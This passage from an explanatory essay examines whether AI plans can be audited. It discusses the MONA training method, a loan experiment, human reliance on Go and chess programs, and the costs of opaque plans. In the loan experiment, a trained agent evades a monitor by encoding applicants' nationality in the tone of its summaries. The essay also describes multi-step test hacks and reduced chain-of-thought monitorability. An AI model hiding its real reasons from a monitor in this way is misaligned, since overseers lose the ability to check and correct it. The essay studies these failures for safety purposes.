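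MONA does not prevent one-step hacks, such as writing a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. It also fails if the overseer's approval depends on results. In a third experiment, the researchers based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the agent finished the task, and the multi-step hacks returned.

This approach rules out some good plans along with bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues write that AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because its value surprised people. They still think a MONA agent could outperform people, since recognising a good step is easier than finding one. An overseer can also approve more by consulting a research team or a prediction market, but then has to trust those predictors. In 2025 they did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, whose mistakes people could still mostly detect and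 correct.

### Is a plan in stages easier to audit?

Subgoals give an auditor smaller things to examine and points at which to compare predictions with results. But an auditor who approves every stage may still approve a harmful plan. If a bank examines only transfers above £10,000, thirty transfers of £9,000 move £270,000 without attracting attention, so someone also has to check the total. In the grid experiment, pushing a box past the camera was an ordinary move, and in the code experiment each easy test was correct, but in both cases the combination of steps caused harm.

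A subgoal can also hide how the agent will achieve it. At Bengio's workshop, the researcher Alessandro Lazaric said that a high-level plan is coherent only if the lower levels can reliably handle whatever comes up. An auditor reading the plan relies on the lower levels too. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a profit-seeking agent that discovers it can email people ransomware. Its plan might include "Contact potential customers" whether or not it intends to send ransomware.

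The written plan may also differ from what the agent does, as when language-model agents abandoned the plans in their prompts. Farquhar and colleagues' third experiment shows how training can produce a more serious mismatch. An agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor read everything the agent wrote and penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time.

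With ordinary training, the agent almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. The summary for a Welsh teacher described her finances favourably, while the summary for an otherwise identical English teacher stressed how little money she had left over. When the researchers changed only the nationality on applications, the agent's performance fell sharply, but the MONA agents' performance did not change.

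An auditor who read one of these summaries would have found a sensible list of financial reasons. The researchers exposed the deception only by altering the input, much as one can test a chess commentator's explanation by altering the position. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought had become less monitorable, meaning that its written reasoning was less useful for detecting what the model was doing.

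A plan in stages is therefore easier to audit if the agent has to follow it, the auditor considers the stages together, and someone tests whether the stated reasons affect the decisions. Otherwise, it may only be easier to read.

### When people stop checking

All these methods depend on people continuing to think for themselves, which is harder when the planner is usually right. In *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI*, Nuñez (2026) describes teaching at an online Go school whose practice league had no ratings or prizes. Nuñez estimates that about half the students used an AI program in at least one game and one in ten did so habitually. Most said they did it out of curiosity or laziness. Some allowed themselves any move that the program rated as losing no more than a set number of points, and believed they were still in control and improving.

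People who looked for cheating usually consulted a program of their own, and once they had seen its choice, the suspicious move seemed natural. The same could happen to anyone who checks a plan after seeing the planner's evaluation. They could guard against this by writing down their own judgement before looking at the evaluation.

Nuñez, who calls the article anecdotal, also claims that professional play has improved only in the first 60 moves, where memorised sequences help most. More encouragingly, Treacy (2025) reports in *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go* that, across nearly 750,000 moves, professionals made better decisions when they used strategies suggested by AI. Neither account shows whether players can now tell when a program is wrong, as a checker must.

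*Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do*, by Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, measured the effect of advice more directly in an experiment with about 300 chess players. Players saw the best move at some critical moments. In other games, they learned only that the moment was critical. Players who saw the best move did better on that move but worse on the following moves, which they had to choose without help. A warning alone helped less on the critical move but also improved the later moves. For expert players, the warning gave more than 70 per cent of the benefit of seeing the move.

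Both kinds of help were better than none, so the result doesn't justify ignoring AI advice. It suggests that a planner should point a checker to the decisions that matter most before revealing its own answers. But less experienced players gained less from warnings, and people who check plans beyond their understanding are in much the same position.

### What it costs to insist on a plan people can follow

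Suppose a company has a plan it understands, with a 0.60 chance of success, and an AI offers the plan with the highest estimated chance of success out of 100 that nobody can understand. If the AI's errors are as large as in the earlier example, its plan has an estimated chance of 0.78 but a real chance of about 0.56, so the company should refuse it. If the errors have a standard deviation of only 0.02, the estimate is about 0.64 and the real chance about 0.62, so the company should accept the plan even though its estimate is lower than in the first case.

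Go programs are mostly in the second situation, and people can confirm this from thousands of games. A player who rejects every unexplained move will lose more often and be no safer. Irving and colleagues suggest that for higher-stakes decisions, people may do better to wait for AI whose answers they can check, if the delay is acceptable.

A small chance of disaster can reverse the decision even when the estimates are good. If success is worth 1, ordinary failure 0 and a disaster −20, a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster lowers the expected value by 0.02, which is more than the opaque plan's advantage of slightly under 0.02. To rule out a risk of that size from the track record alone, the company would need about 3,000 comparable plans without a disaster.
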